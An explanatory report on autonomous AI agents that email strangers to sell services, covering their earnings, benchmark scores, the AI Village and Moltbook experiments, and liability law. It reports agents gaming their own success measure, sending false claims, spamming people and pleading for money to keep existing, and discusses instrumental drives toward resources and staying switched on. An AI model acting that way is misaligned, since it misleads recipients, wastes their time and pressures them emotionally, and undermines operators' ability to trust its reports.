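Tenner's email to Schneier describes an agent trying to reach clients and get paid without a platform's help. It had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, under rules that barred it from using its operator's identity or bypassing identity checks. The email is the agent's own account, written about twenty hours into the task, and no one appears to have checked it independently.

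By that account, email was easier than the other steps. Tenner set up its own mail server without buying a domain or supplying a card or phone number, and other servers accepted six of its seven messages. The seventh failed because Tenner's machine had no reverse DNS entry. Tenner had full control of the machine but couldn't create the entry, because only the owner of the block of IP addresses could do that. The error code in the email is the standard one for a failed reverse DNS check, so this part of the story is at least coherent.

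Tenner concluded that large providers such as Google are more lenient than small ones. Seven messages are far too few to establish that, and agentatwork reported the opposite with its own server. A server that accepts a message may still file it as spam, which the sender can't see. Schneier confirmed that he received Tenner's email but didn't say whether it came from the server Tenner described.

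Tenner had much more trouble opening accounts. It ran into captchas at four Mastodon servers, at Substack and at most of the Lemmy forums it tried. One forum deleted its post because the account was less than a week old. Reddit's sign-up page needed a full web browser, which was too much for a small rented server. Tenner wrote that GitHub and Hacker News had refused its data-centre address "outright", but in the next line it wrote that Hacker News had let it register and then hidden its posts from other readers. Hacker News may have refused it at first and later let it in, but Tenner's email doesn't include an explanation. Tenner also complained that websites treat a bot that says it is a bot exactly like one that hides it.

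Tenner's main claim was that identity checks had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours", because other barriers always came first. Much of this was due to its deadline. Tenner ruled out Stripe, PayPal, Gumroad, Upwork and Fiverr because they would take at least two days to pay, and it had only one. It is unclear from the email whether Tenner applied to these companies or only read their terms. With a month, it would probably have reached their identity checks, and then its own rules would have stopped it. So Tenner's experience is evidence that an agent in a hurry hits other barriers first, but not that identity checks are unimportant.

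Tenner then tried a task market built for AI agents. It accepted a wallet key that Tenner had generated thirty seconds earlier and required no proof of identity. The market held rewards in escrow, as freelance marketplaces do, but on a public blockchain where anyone could read the balances. Tenner found that the advertised rewards added up to about twice the money in escrow. The shortfall may have affected every task or only some of them, but either way, an agent that trusted the listings could have done the work and found that there wasn't enough money to pay it.

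Only one task would have paid quickly enough, but it required a stake of $13.27 for a chance at a pot of $10.50, and Tenner couldn't afford the stake. The task makes sense only if the winner gets the stake back, which is unclear from the email.

An outsider could check the escrow figures against the blockchain, but the email doesn't name the market or the accounts. Tenner published a fuller ledger, including its own errors and two corrections. Most of these agents disclose less, but the ledger was on Tenner's own server, so it isn't independent evidence. Colony-0 lists similar obstacles, but it is also an agent reporting on itself. The sign-up barriers are the most believable part, since many websites openly use captchas and restrict new accounts. The email mentions no earnings.

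## Can agents earn enough to cover their costs?

Tenner's email to Schneier records no income, and most other agents with published accounts have earned little or nothing. A few have made sales, but where an account gives both costs and earnings, the agent has usually cost more to run than it earned.

Most of the difficulty seems to be finding someone who will pay. Some of the agents' work is poor, but the best models became much better at freelance jobs during 2026 without a similar jump in the agents' earnings.

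### How good is the work?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how often an AI agent can do a freelance job well enough for a client to accept the result. Two American organisations run it, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 past projects, collected from 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects include animated adverts, floor plans, jewellery designs and data analysis. The median project paid $200 and took the freelancer 11.5 hours.

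The agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators then compare this with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equally good. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that the agent passes.

When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third involved missing or unfinished pieces, such as a video that stopped early. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A Dutch report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), lists the top scores on 10 November as 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's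 GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the rise since 2025 comes from a more generous set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the July models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. That budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, up from $30 in the original test. A seller or buyer with enough money could use the same set-up, so the higher scores are still a fair guide to what these models can do with it.

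Even the best model fails most of the projects, and the test leaves out jobs that require talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) pointed out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, later tried models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring guide. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in a further test, including those two, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

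Razzlo's $20 research brief is probably easier for a model than the average RLI project, because report writing and data retrieval were among the few areas where agents succeeded even in 2025. But smaller jobs aren't always easier for agents. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the RLI don't fall as projects take people longer, and that agents still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

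Most of the agents that write to strangers also can't afford the best model. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The average iLands agent spends about 23 cents a day, which would buy fewer than 6,000 written tokens, or a few thousand words, with nothing left for reading web pages.

A rough calculation suggests that a top model could now cover its computing costs if it had a large budget and somebody else found the clients. The 240 RLI projects were worth $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. If Fable 5.2 attempted them all, did equally well on cheap and expensive ones, and collected the freelancer's full price for each one it passed, it would earn about $248 per attempt at its pass rate of 41.3%. That is more than the $150 that the testers allowed Fable 5 to spend. Fable 5, which passed 15.8%, would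 have earned about $95. However, clients would surely push for a lower price from a machine.

### Two shops with customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have tried something close to this. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now an old model. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over office chat, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

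The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, according to Anthropic. Staff talked Claudius into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online. Anthropic reported later in 2025 that newer models and better tools for tracking costs had greatly improved the business's results, although staff could still talk the agent into bad deals.

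Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulates a similar business. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders goods from suppliers by email, and sets the prices in a vending machine. Its score is its net worth at the end. In the first results, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, while the one human tester finished with $844. But the model's results varied widely. In some runs the agent misunderstood a delivery, stopped selling and never recovered, and in one it tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. A harder version covers a simulated year, and Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished it with about $8,000.

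These results are encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to manage a business, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an agent can find one customer by email. Claudius had an office full of hungry people, and the simulation supplies buyers automatically. A person buying a can of cola also knows what is in it, whereas Razzlo had to persuade Jay that he wanted a research brief, and then that a program he had never heard of could write a good one.

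### What agents report earning

In late August 2026, an agent called Kudzu emailed 404 Media to dispute one of its articles and describe its own failure to make money (Koebler, 2026, *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*). Kudzu wrote that it ran on a laptop and that its creator had told it to earn money. It said it had tried six markets and earned $0, while its creator had spent $147.17 on computing.

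Nobody has independently confirmed those figures. But Kudzu's explanation in the email is good: "there is nothing I do that better-distributed software doesn't already do for free."

Other accounts describe similar results. In *15 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent*, the agent Kai describes starting with a server, about $10 in cryptocurrency and an instruction to become self-sustaining, and earning nothing in 15 days. *My AI agent has been trying to make money for 15 days*, by the operator WP Multitool, also reports earnings of $0. That agent ran every two hours and began by building a tool to predict which tweets would go viral. It was not allowed to spend the operator's money or use the operator's accounts. In *Day 4 P&L*, the agent Colony-0 claims to have earned about five cents from 84 hours of activity, which included 14 articles and 138 direct messages.

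These short trials don't establish much on their own, because a human freelancer with no contacts might also earn nothing in the first two weeks. samiopenlife, a blog presented as the work of an agent called Sami, covers a longer period and reports $2,370 spent and $50 earned over 79 days. The spending figure is exactly 79 times Sami's $30 daily budget, so it may be what Sami was allowed to spend rather than what it actually spent. Even if the true cost was a tenth of that, Sami lost money.

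Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a post on a vendor's blog, presents what seems to be the same agent as a success story. It describes a Japanese project that gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money, and Sami supposedly survived by freelancing. But at $30 a day, $600 lasts 20 days, and Sami's $50 would add less than two more. If Sami's own numbers are even roughly right, someone else was still paying most of its expenses. An agent's survival is therefore poor evidence that it earns enough to cover its costs. On iLands too, users buy most of the tokens.

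Some agents do sell things. Olivia (2026), in *I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks, 2 sales, $54*, reports selling two copies of a $27 pack of instruction files for Cursor, a programming tool. Both buyers read an article on a site for developers, followed it to a public collection of code, and went from there to the shop. They found the product themselves and could look at some of the agent's work before paying. Olivia doesn't credit either sale to a cold message.

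The most successful of these agents is Earendel, whose operator gave it $50 and told it to earn the price of a $750 computer. *I gave my AI agent $50*, the operator's account, reports that it succeeded. On its first day, Earendel wrote and designed a free pack of prompts and earned $3.55 from one person who chose to pay. The next day, the operator's post on Reddit drew more than 200,000 views, and downloads rose from 43 to 156. Earendel may have made everything it sold, but its operator found much of the audience, which probably came for the story of an agent trying to buy a computer. Similarly, Pip sold Shevlin a text about itself. Attracting buyers with the agent's own story works best for the first few agents to try it.

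The published accounts are not a representative sample, so nobody can calculate a typical agent's income from them. Operators of profitable agents have good reason to keep their methods quiet, while an agent that earned nothing makes a good headline. On the other hand, many agents must have stopped without anyone writing about them.

Better payment systems might help, as the interviewee quoted by Osmonbekov suggested. But Olivia's shop could already take payments, and it sold two items in ten weeks. Elif had no revenue after three weeks and said the actual problem was distribution, because it had no network or reputation to bring in customers.

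### Why a good worker may find no buyers

If Jay wants a brief on six competing database programs, he can paste their names into a chatbot himself and have a draft in minutes, perhaps under a subscription he already pays for. He also knows his own product and can ask follow-up questions. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes that model as an automated engineer that anyone can hire for less than $6 an hour. An agent that resells a model's work therefore has to add something, such as unusual data or a skill the buyer lacks. Often it adds only the idea for the job. Koebler reports that one agent noticed that 404 Media wasn't blocking it and offered a $399 "audit" of which AI crawlers the site blocks. That information is in a public file that 404 Media wrote.

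This isn't a complete explanation, because people do pay for things they could do themselves, such as cleaning and accounting. But they normally choose someone with a reputation, or at least someone they could complain about. Razzlo had no past clients to offer as references, and Jay had no idea who had set it up. If the brief turned out to be rubbish, the operator could presumably make another agent with another name.

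*The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI-generated work makes up one in six models on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used in games and films, but brings in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. On average, an AI-generated model earns about one-eighteenth as much as other models on the site. CGTrader says this reflects a lack of trust in AI. Quality must also play a part, since a fifth of the buyers in its survey had tried AI and found it not good enough. Recent uploads have also had less time to sell, and some may be cheaper. Still, this is a much larger test of demand than a few agents' diaries, and AI-made goods do badly even on an established site where buyers can see what they are getting.

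The buyer also has to check the work, which can cost more than the work itself. If Jay's time is worth $60 an hour, twenty minutes checking Razzlo's brief costs him another $20. He might need only a quick look at work from a person he had hired before.

A buyer can't safely leave the checking of an agent's work to another model. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models, where its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators'. When the Center applied the judge to newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. Its pass rate for Claude Opus 4.8 was also more than double the human evaluators'. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the problem. Buyers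 may need to inspect agents' work more carefully as its appearance improves.

### Illustration: breaking even on messages

Suppose an agent spends $0.05 to research, write and send each message, and a job pays $20. One job pays for 400 messages, so the agent recovers the cost of its messages if one in 400 leads to a job.

If doing the job also uses $2 of computing, the agent has $18 of its $20 fee left for messages and must win one job for every 360 messages to break even. The required success rate falls if messages get cheaper. At half a cent each, the $20 fee would pay for 4,000 messages before computing costs.

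These figures are invented, and nobody has published the number of emails that iLands agents send for each sale. Colony-0's 138 messages are too few to estimate it, because an agent that wins one job per 400 messages on average would still have about a 70% chance of winning nothing from its first 138. But the low threshold helps explain why an operator might let an agent continue after a hundred people have ignored it.

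### Illustration: the cost to everyone else

Suppose 80,000 agents, roughly the number on iLands, each send one message a day offering their services, and each message takes its recipient ten seconds to dismiss. Recipients would spend a total of 800,000 seconds, or about 222 hours, dismissing these offers every day. That is equivalent to almost 28 people each working an eight-hour day.

If we combine the two illustrations, an agent that breaks even sends 400 messages for each job, and the recipients spend about 67 minutes in total dismissing them. If their time is worth $20 an hour, they lose about $22 worth of time, which is more than the client pays for the job. The agent still breaks even because its accounts don't include that loss. Together, all 80,000 agents would need 200 sales a day to break even on their messages.

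Real agents don't each send one message a day. Some send none, and filters stop some messages before anyone sees them. But ten seconds is too short an estimate for the better emails, like the ones Jay and Danjou received, which take longer to read because they look as if a person might have written them.

### Do cheap sellers help buyers?

There is a reasonable case for these agents. A $20 brief could be useful to someone who would never pay a consultant $200. Low-priced sellers also push down prices, which usually benefits customers. And the agents should get better than they are in 2026, since the models they run on keep improving.

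According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety says the best RLI score is doubling every three months, which fits its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year. The doubling can't continue for long, because a score can't exceed 100%, but the failure rate could still fall quickly. The best model, Fable 5.2, also costs considerably less than Fable 5.1. Within months, poor work may no longer be a reason to dismiss the agents.

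There is also evidence that cheap AI benefits buyers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the American consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning the value users get beyond what they pay, had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. But people presumably get most of this by using models directly. The estimate supports the claim that Jay benefits from cheap research, but he has little reason to buy it from Razzlo, since his own chatbot also improves when models do.

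The better argument for paid help is that some clients who have access to AI still hire. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published on 10 November 2026, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Both companies have an interest in this finding, since OpenAI sells the models and Upwork takes a share of freelancers' fees. If they are right, knowing how to use a model well is still worth paying for. But these clients post jobs on a marketplace that handles escrow and reviews, so they aren't hiring a stranger who wrote to them first.

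An agent could copy some of this by charging only after the client accepts the work, building up a public record, or putting samples where people can find them, as Olivia did. Leo Ashford's free correction to Smith's error page was a sensible start, since Smith could check it before spending anything. These methods address the buyer's doubts directly and make most of the cold emails unnecessary. A better model would make them more effective.

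So far, the evidence supports the optimists on the quality of agents' work but offers very little support for their optimism about sales. But poor sales won't necessarily reduce the number of agents. A business that loses money eventually closes, while an agent can keep writing to strangers for as long as its operator is willing to pay for the tokens. Some operators pay because they enjoy watching their agents try to find work.

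## Who decides that an agent will write to a stranger?

An operator who pays for an agent's tokens may not know whom the agent is emailing. The press often concludes that the agents decide for themselves. Tom's Guide's *This isn't a Turing test scenario*, for example, describes agents "taking matters into their own hands".

In most of the documented cases, people chose the agent's goal, tools and budget, and those choices already made it likely that the agent would email a stranger. But nobody seems to have chosen the recipient or approved the wording.

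### What went into Razzlo's email

The $20 offer to Jay had at least four causes.

The user who created Razzlo described a character, but Jay never saw the description. The user may have asked for a market researcher, or just for someone curious and hard-working.

PawLogic supplied a budget that shrinks with every action and a way to email people outside the platform. If a model's input includes the falling balance and the email tool, a sales email is a fairly obvious output, although PawLogic called scarcity "a natural constraint rather than a forced script" in its launch announcement.

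The model provider trained the model on a huge amount of human writing, which presumably included sales letters and advice for freelancers. Without that training, Razzlo couldn't have produced a competent pitch. Training also affects what an agent tends to do, and PawLogic reported that agents running on different families of models showed recurring tendencies.

The rest came from Razzlo's own run, including the choice of Jay as the recipient and the email's argument that his product was under pressure from both established database programs and open-source app builders. Jay quotes that argument on the DB Pro site, and nothing in his account suggests that a person chose him or read it before he did.

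It makes no sense to give each of these causes a percentage. Without an email tool, Razzlo could not have written to Jay however low its balance was. With another model or character, Razzlo might have sent Jay a different email or none. Several parties could each have prevented the email, so showing that one of them contributed doesn't clear the others.

### What Tang denied

Tang told Sebo that there was no platform directive or human orchestration behind the emails, and he may well be right that nobody ordered them. His critics mostly object to how the platform is designed. Smith wrote in Tedium that iLands had in effect built "Fiverr for autonomous bots", and Koebler described gig work as the platform's entire purpose. *Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026), an issue of Dan Hon's newsletter Things That Caught My Attention, describes such systems as "incentivized to keep expanding their reach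 without obvious safeguards".

Tang and his critics can both be right. Suppose a company pays its salespeople only commission, gives each of them a phone, and fires anyone who sells nothing for a month. One of them calls Jay, though the company never told anyone to call him. If Jay complains that the pay scheme led to the call, he is right, but the company can also truthfully reply that nobody ordered it.

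PawLogic could have given each agent a fixed allowance, let agents earn only from customers who came to them, or made users approve messages to outsiders. Any of these would have reduced the emails without changing the agents' characters or models.

The company also rewards outreach that works. It features Pip on its home page, and it says that an agent's memory turns successful methods into reusable skills. An agent that makes a sale by cold email should therefore become more likely to send another.

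The budget made cold emails likely across tens of thousands of agents, but what any one of them did also depended on its character, its model and what it happened to find. Rob, the songwriting agent, opened a storefront, and Lelo earned its only tokens from somebody it already knew.

PawLogic could have foreseen this, because a well-publicised experiment seven months before iLands launched had shown what can happen when agents have an open-ended goal and an email account.

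### The AI Village

The experiment was the AI Village, which the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and a Google account, and the agents share a group chat. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, writes in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers usually set a new goal each week, then send one to four further messages to steer the agents. Sage pays for the computing, so the agents don't have to earn anything to keep running.

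On 22 December 2025, the organisers told ten agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could that week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the message, which did not mention email. But the agents sent hundreds of thank-you emails to programmers and teachers. On the first day, Claude Opus sent 11 and Claude Haiku sent 24. These counts come from a summary written by another Claude model, and AI Digest warns that the summary may contain mistakes.

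One email is much better documented. On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, to thank him for his work. Pike was furious and said so publicly. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the project's own logs. The agent found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which shows the author's email address. It typed the recipient, subject and text over several sessions. Then it pressed send, checked that its count of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59, and recorded the act of kindness as complete.

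Pike hadn't confirmed anything at that point. The organisers had asked for acts that people appreciated, but the agent counted emails it had sent. Nobody had chosen Pike or suggested email, and the agent had replaced the organisers' test with an easier one, probably encouraged by the words "as many". This is good evidence that an agent can contribute something of its own.

Two other well-known programmers complained. Dan Abramov asked the agent to tell the whole Village that spamming people isn't kind, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop."

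While working on two earlier goals in the Village, reducing global poverty and creating a popular puzzle game, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

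One of the falsehoods grew as the agents repeated it. The charity Heifer International turned down the agents' tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. Later emails claimed that Heifer was using the tool around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and the false claim in its notes and still repeated the claim. The organisers found no stated intention to lie in the agents' written reasoning.

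Other models behaved differently with the same goals. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each sent only seven emails, and Gemini's were truthful. OpenAI's o3 sent none. This suggests the choice of model matters a lot, although there were only a few agents and they influenced one another.

On 26 December, the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails and added the rule to their prompts. They soon barred contributions and comments on GitHub as well. Binksmith told Willison that the organisers should probably have acted during the poverty goal, but he thought the emails had wasted little of anyone's time. He said the agents needed email accounts because the project tests how well they handle real-world tasks.

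The organisers later tightened the system. An agent that wants to contact a person must now submit the recipient and the text, and a human approves or refuses the request. Binksmith says the message has to provide substantial value to the recipient. The organisers found that agents often overestimated this value or didn't consider it at all. Agents can still answer people who write to them first.

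The Village agents had no bills to pay, yet they wrote to hundreds of strangers. An email account and a goal that rewards quantity can therefore be enough to make agents send mass email, even without a shrinking budget. The budget does help explain why iLands agents ask for money, while the Village agents mostly offered thanks.

Willison concluded that only humans should decide to take up a stranger's time. He also criticised the project for signing the emails "Claude Opus 4.5", because some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. Damien Charlotin, commenting on Schneier's blog, argued that agents should contact third parties in some circumstances, such as whistleblowing or seeking legal advice. Those exceptions are reasonable, but they don't cover thank-you notes or $20 research briefs.

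### How much of Moltbook was human?

Anyone can read the AI Village's logs. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, showed how hard it is to tell who is behind a message without such logs. Agents there seemed to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism, and declare hostility to humanity. Many people took this as a sign of what agents do when left alone.

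People could post on Moltbook too. NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?* reported that Gal Nagli, of the security company Wiz, pointed out that anyone with an access key could publish text that appeared to come from an agent. Wiz also found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 each. Even when an agent wrote the post, a person may have picked the subject. A commentary published by WBUR (2026) described users directing their bots to a topic, after which other bots joined in.

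Li (2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*) tried to measure the human share from the timing of posts. Agents built with OpenClaw typically wake on a schedule, every four hours or more, so one that runs undisturbed should post at fairly regular intervals. A person breaks this pattern by telling the agent to post right away. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give about 0.1, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 11 hours, which have the same average, give more than 1.

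Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were in the autonomous group, 54.8% in the human-influenced group, and the rest in between. None of six widely spread themes began with a clearly autonomous account, although Li couldn't classify the first author's timing for two of them.

One of those two themes shows how a platform can shape what agents write. Many agents referred to "my human", which journalists found striking. Moltbook used the phrase in its instructions to agents, where it suggested that they share something they had helped their human with.

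The percentages are unreliable because an agent that reacts to news or has technical faults will also post irregularly. Li found no significant link between an account's timing and either the content of its posts or the characteristics of its owner's profile, so the argument relies mainly on what happened after a 44-hour shutdown. Li says operators had to reconnect their agents by hand and that the irregular accounts came back first. But this contradicts Li's explanation elsewhere in the paper for a later rise in regular accounts, which is that scheduled agents needed no manual work and came back before the humans did.

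Regular timing also doesn't rule out human direction. A person can write an agent's personality file, give it a political or commercial goal, and leave it to post every four hours. Four accounts produced about 32% of the comments in Li's main comment count, nearly all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Clearly no person was typing each comment, but somebody had probably set up the software to flood the site.

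Other estimates have similar problems. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* estimated that humans had probably written 54 of 93 popular posts it had flagged as power-seeking, based mostly on a language model's opinion of the writing style. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that had published 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. That pace suggests automation, but the researchers had not checked that every account belonged to an agent.

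Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of Moltbook was autonomous, but humans were involved enough that a strange post there was poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. An agent's claim in an email that nobody dictated its pitch is also weak evidence. One commenter on Schneier's blog described how an operator might give an agent its orders and tell it to keep them secret.

### Why almost any goal leads to money

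An agent might ask for money even if no human suggested it. Arden wrote a history of a tunnel and Rob writes songs, but both need tokens for every step, so a plan that includes getting more tokens is likely to achieve more than one that lets them run out. AI researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as money, access and staying switched on.

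This requires only that the system can work out which actions help with its goal. It doesn't have to value its own existence or feel anything about its ending. If it did value existence for its own sake, we might expect it to keep collecting tokens after finishing its work, or to abandon the work to save tokens.

That test is hard to apply on iLands because the agents have no end point. PawLogic designed them to continue after each job, with their earnings and memories intact. Continuing is therefore close to being their assigned goal, and looking for tokens is part of pursuing it.

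Imitation probably plays a part too. People have written a great deal about being broke and looking for work, and models learn from what people write. Yun called its job search "a survival mechanic", which accurately described a rule of the platform. Menow's *À court de tokens, des intelligences artificielles commencent à demander du travail* pointed out that a system can generate this kind of language about a technical limit without being afraid of dying.

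The behaviour can still be harmful. An agent can compete with people for resources without wanting to survive, just as a chess program can take your queen without any emotional desire to win.

### Appeals to survival

Some agents write to people who study whether AI could be conscious. In late February 2026, months before Pip's email, an agent that said it ran on Claude Sonnet emailed Shevlin. The agent discussed his recent paper and told him that his work addressed questions it "actually" faced. Tom's Guide later presented this as an agent writing to him on its own.

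By then the person behind the agent had come forward. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, had built it in 306 lines of code. He gave it memory, web access and a limited amount of credit, and told it to decide what it wanted to do and who it would become. It turned to philosophy papers and wrote to Shevlin and two researchers at AI companies. Shevlin replied, but the agent couldn't read his answer.

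Yue hadn't told the agent to email Shevlin. But an instruction to work out who you will become strongly pushes an agent towards questions about the self, particularly if its model was trained on human writing. The agent had limited credit but, as far as the reports show, didn't ask Shevlin for money. Scarcity affects what agents do, but the instructions that come with it seem to matter at least as much.

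Other agents have been more direct. Tom's Guide reported that one asked Toby Ord for financial support so that it could continue to exist. The agent told him that he had thought carefully about the economics of AI welfare and that it wanted him to see its numbers. This may be the email from the iLands agent Zack Addy, though Tom's Guide doesn't name the sender. Another agent, calling itself Isabella Cognita, offered the researcher Cameron Berg its supposed first-person access to the questions he studies.

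There is a serious argument for caring about the welfare of AI systems. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a system can suffer, and people have often dismissed the suffering of creatures unlike themselves too quickly. Even a small chance that some agents have interests could matter when there are tens of thousands of them.

A moving email is very weak evidence about whether its sender has interests. Shevlin told Fast Company that models tend to talk about consciousness because people do and the models learn from our data. We should therefore expect such emails whether or not the agents sending them experience anything. Yue also warned against personifying agents too much.

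The welfare argument is also a weak reason for Ord or Jay to pay. A donation goes to whichever agent found a sympathetic reader, which may not be the neediest, if any of them needs anything. If Deep Rest harms iLands agents, PawLogic is the obvious party to complain to, because it designed the rule and could change it for all of them.

An agent can truthfully say that it will stop when its credit runs out, and a buyer might want to know that before ordering. The appeal becomes misleading when it presents this as death and leaves out that the agent's memory will survive or that its operator could add credit. A human first name and a picture of a child add to the pressure, even if no one intends them to. One reader of Schneier's blog wrote that he knew the two agents were "statistical engines" and still felt sad reading their emails.

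Paying could also make the problem worse. If a plea brings in money, the agent's memory records that the method worked. PawLogic also plans to train future models on what happens to its agents, so the platform could end up selecting for the most moving pleas without anyone asking for them.

It is unclear how well the pleas work. Pip's sale to Shevlin doesn't show whether they do, because Pip wasn't pleading for help. A fair experiment would be to send the same offer to randomly chosen people, include a line about survival in half of the emails, and compare how many people in each group paid. The recipients should be told afterwards, because they would have given their time to another experiment they hadn't agreed to join.

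## Who is liable for what an agent promises and does?

An operator who didn't choose the recipient of an agent's email, and never read it, may still have to pay for what it says. The person making the claim needs someone to sue and a legal reason why that defendant should pay. The reason may be a broken contract, carelessness, a defamatory statement or a defective product, and each can lead to a different defendant. (Separate rules on spam apply to the email itself.)

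Suppose Nora publishes a newsletter about local business. An AI agent emails her to offer a fact-check for $20, and she sends it a draft profile of a builder called Paul Reeve. The agent reports that the draft leaves out Reeve's fraud conviction, but the conviction belongs to another man with the same name. Nora pays, adds a sentence about the conviction and publishes the profile. Reeve loses a building contract and demands damages.

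Nora is invented, but the mistake is realistic. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) covers the case of Jeffery Battle, who sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had mixed him up with a man of almost the same name who had a terrorism-related conviction.

Four parties might have to answer for the error: Owen, the operator who set the agent up; the platform that hosts it; the company whose model it runs on; and Nora, who published the result. Nora wants her $20 back, plus whatever the error costs her. Reeve wants compensation for the damage to his reputation.

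### Why an AI agent isn't an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and whose acts bind the principal. If a shop's buyer orders fifty coats, the shop has to pay for them. Companies count as persons for this purpose, but software doesn't. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

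So neither Nora nor Reeve can sue the fact-checking agent, and proposals to give AI systems legal personality have not become law. They also can't use the easiest way to hold Owen liable, which is vicarious liability. Under that rule, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) describes a hypothetical artificial agent that posts lies about its owner's coworker, and suggests that vicarious liability might supply useful precedents.

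Lavy, Munden and colleagues, in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, rejected that route for England. They wrote the statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts, which published it in July 2026. It binds no court, but very few cases about AI liability have reached one. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains the reasoning: vicarious liability requires a person who committed the wrong, and an AI system isn't a person. (Whittaker belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters.)

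If Owen's employee had botched the fact-check, Owen could be liable without being at fault. Because software botched it, Nora and Reeve have to show that Owen himself broke a promise, was careless or published the accusation. Oddly, Owen may therefore reduce his risk of liability by replacing the employee with an agent. The UKJT recognises an exception for duties that nobody can delegate, such as a hospital's duty to its patients, but a $20 fact-check is unlikely to involve one.

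### The $20 contract

Nora's best chance is a contract claim. In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted. In the Act, an "electronic agent" is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. According to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. California's version, as reproduced by FindLaw, has the same wording.

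So Nora and Owen can have a contract even if Owen was asleep when she accepted. The Act's drafters mostly had in mind programs that follow fixed rules, but they noted in their commentary that autonomous ones might appear, and they left it to the courts to adapt.

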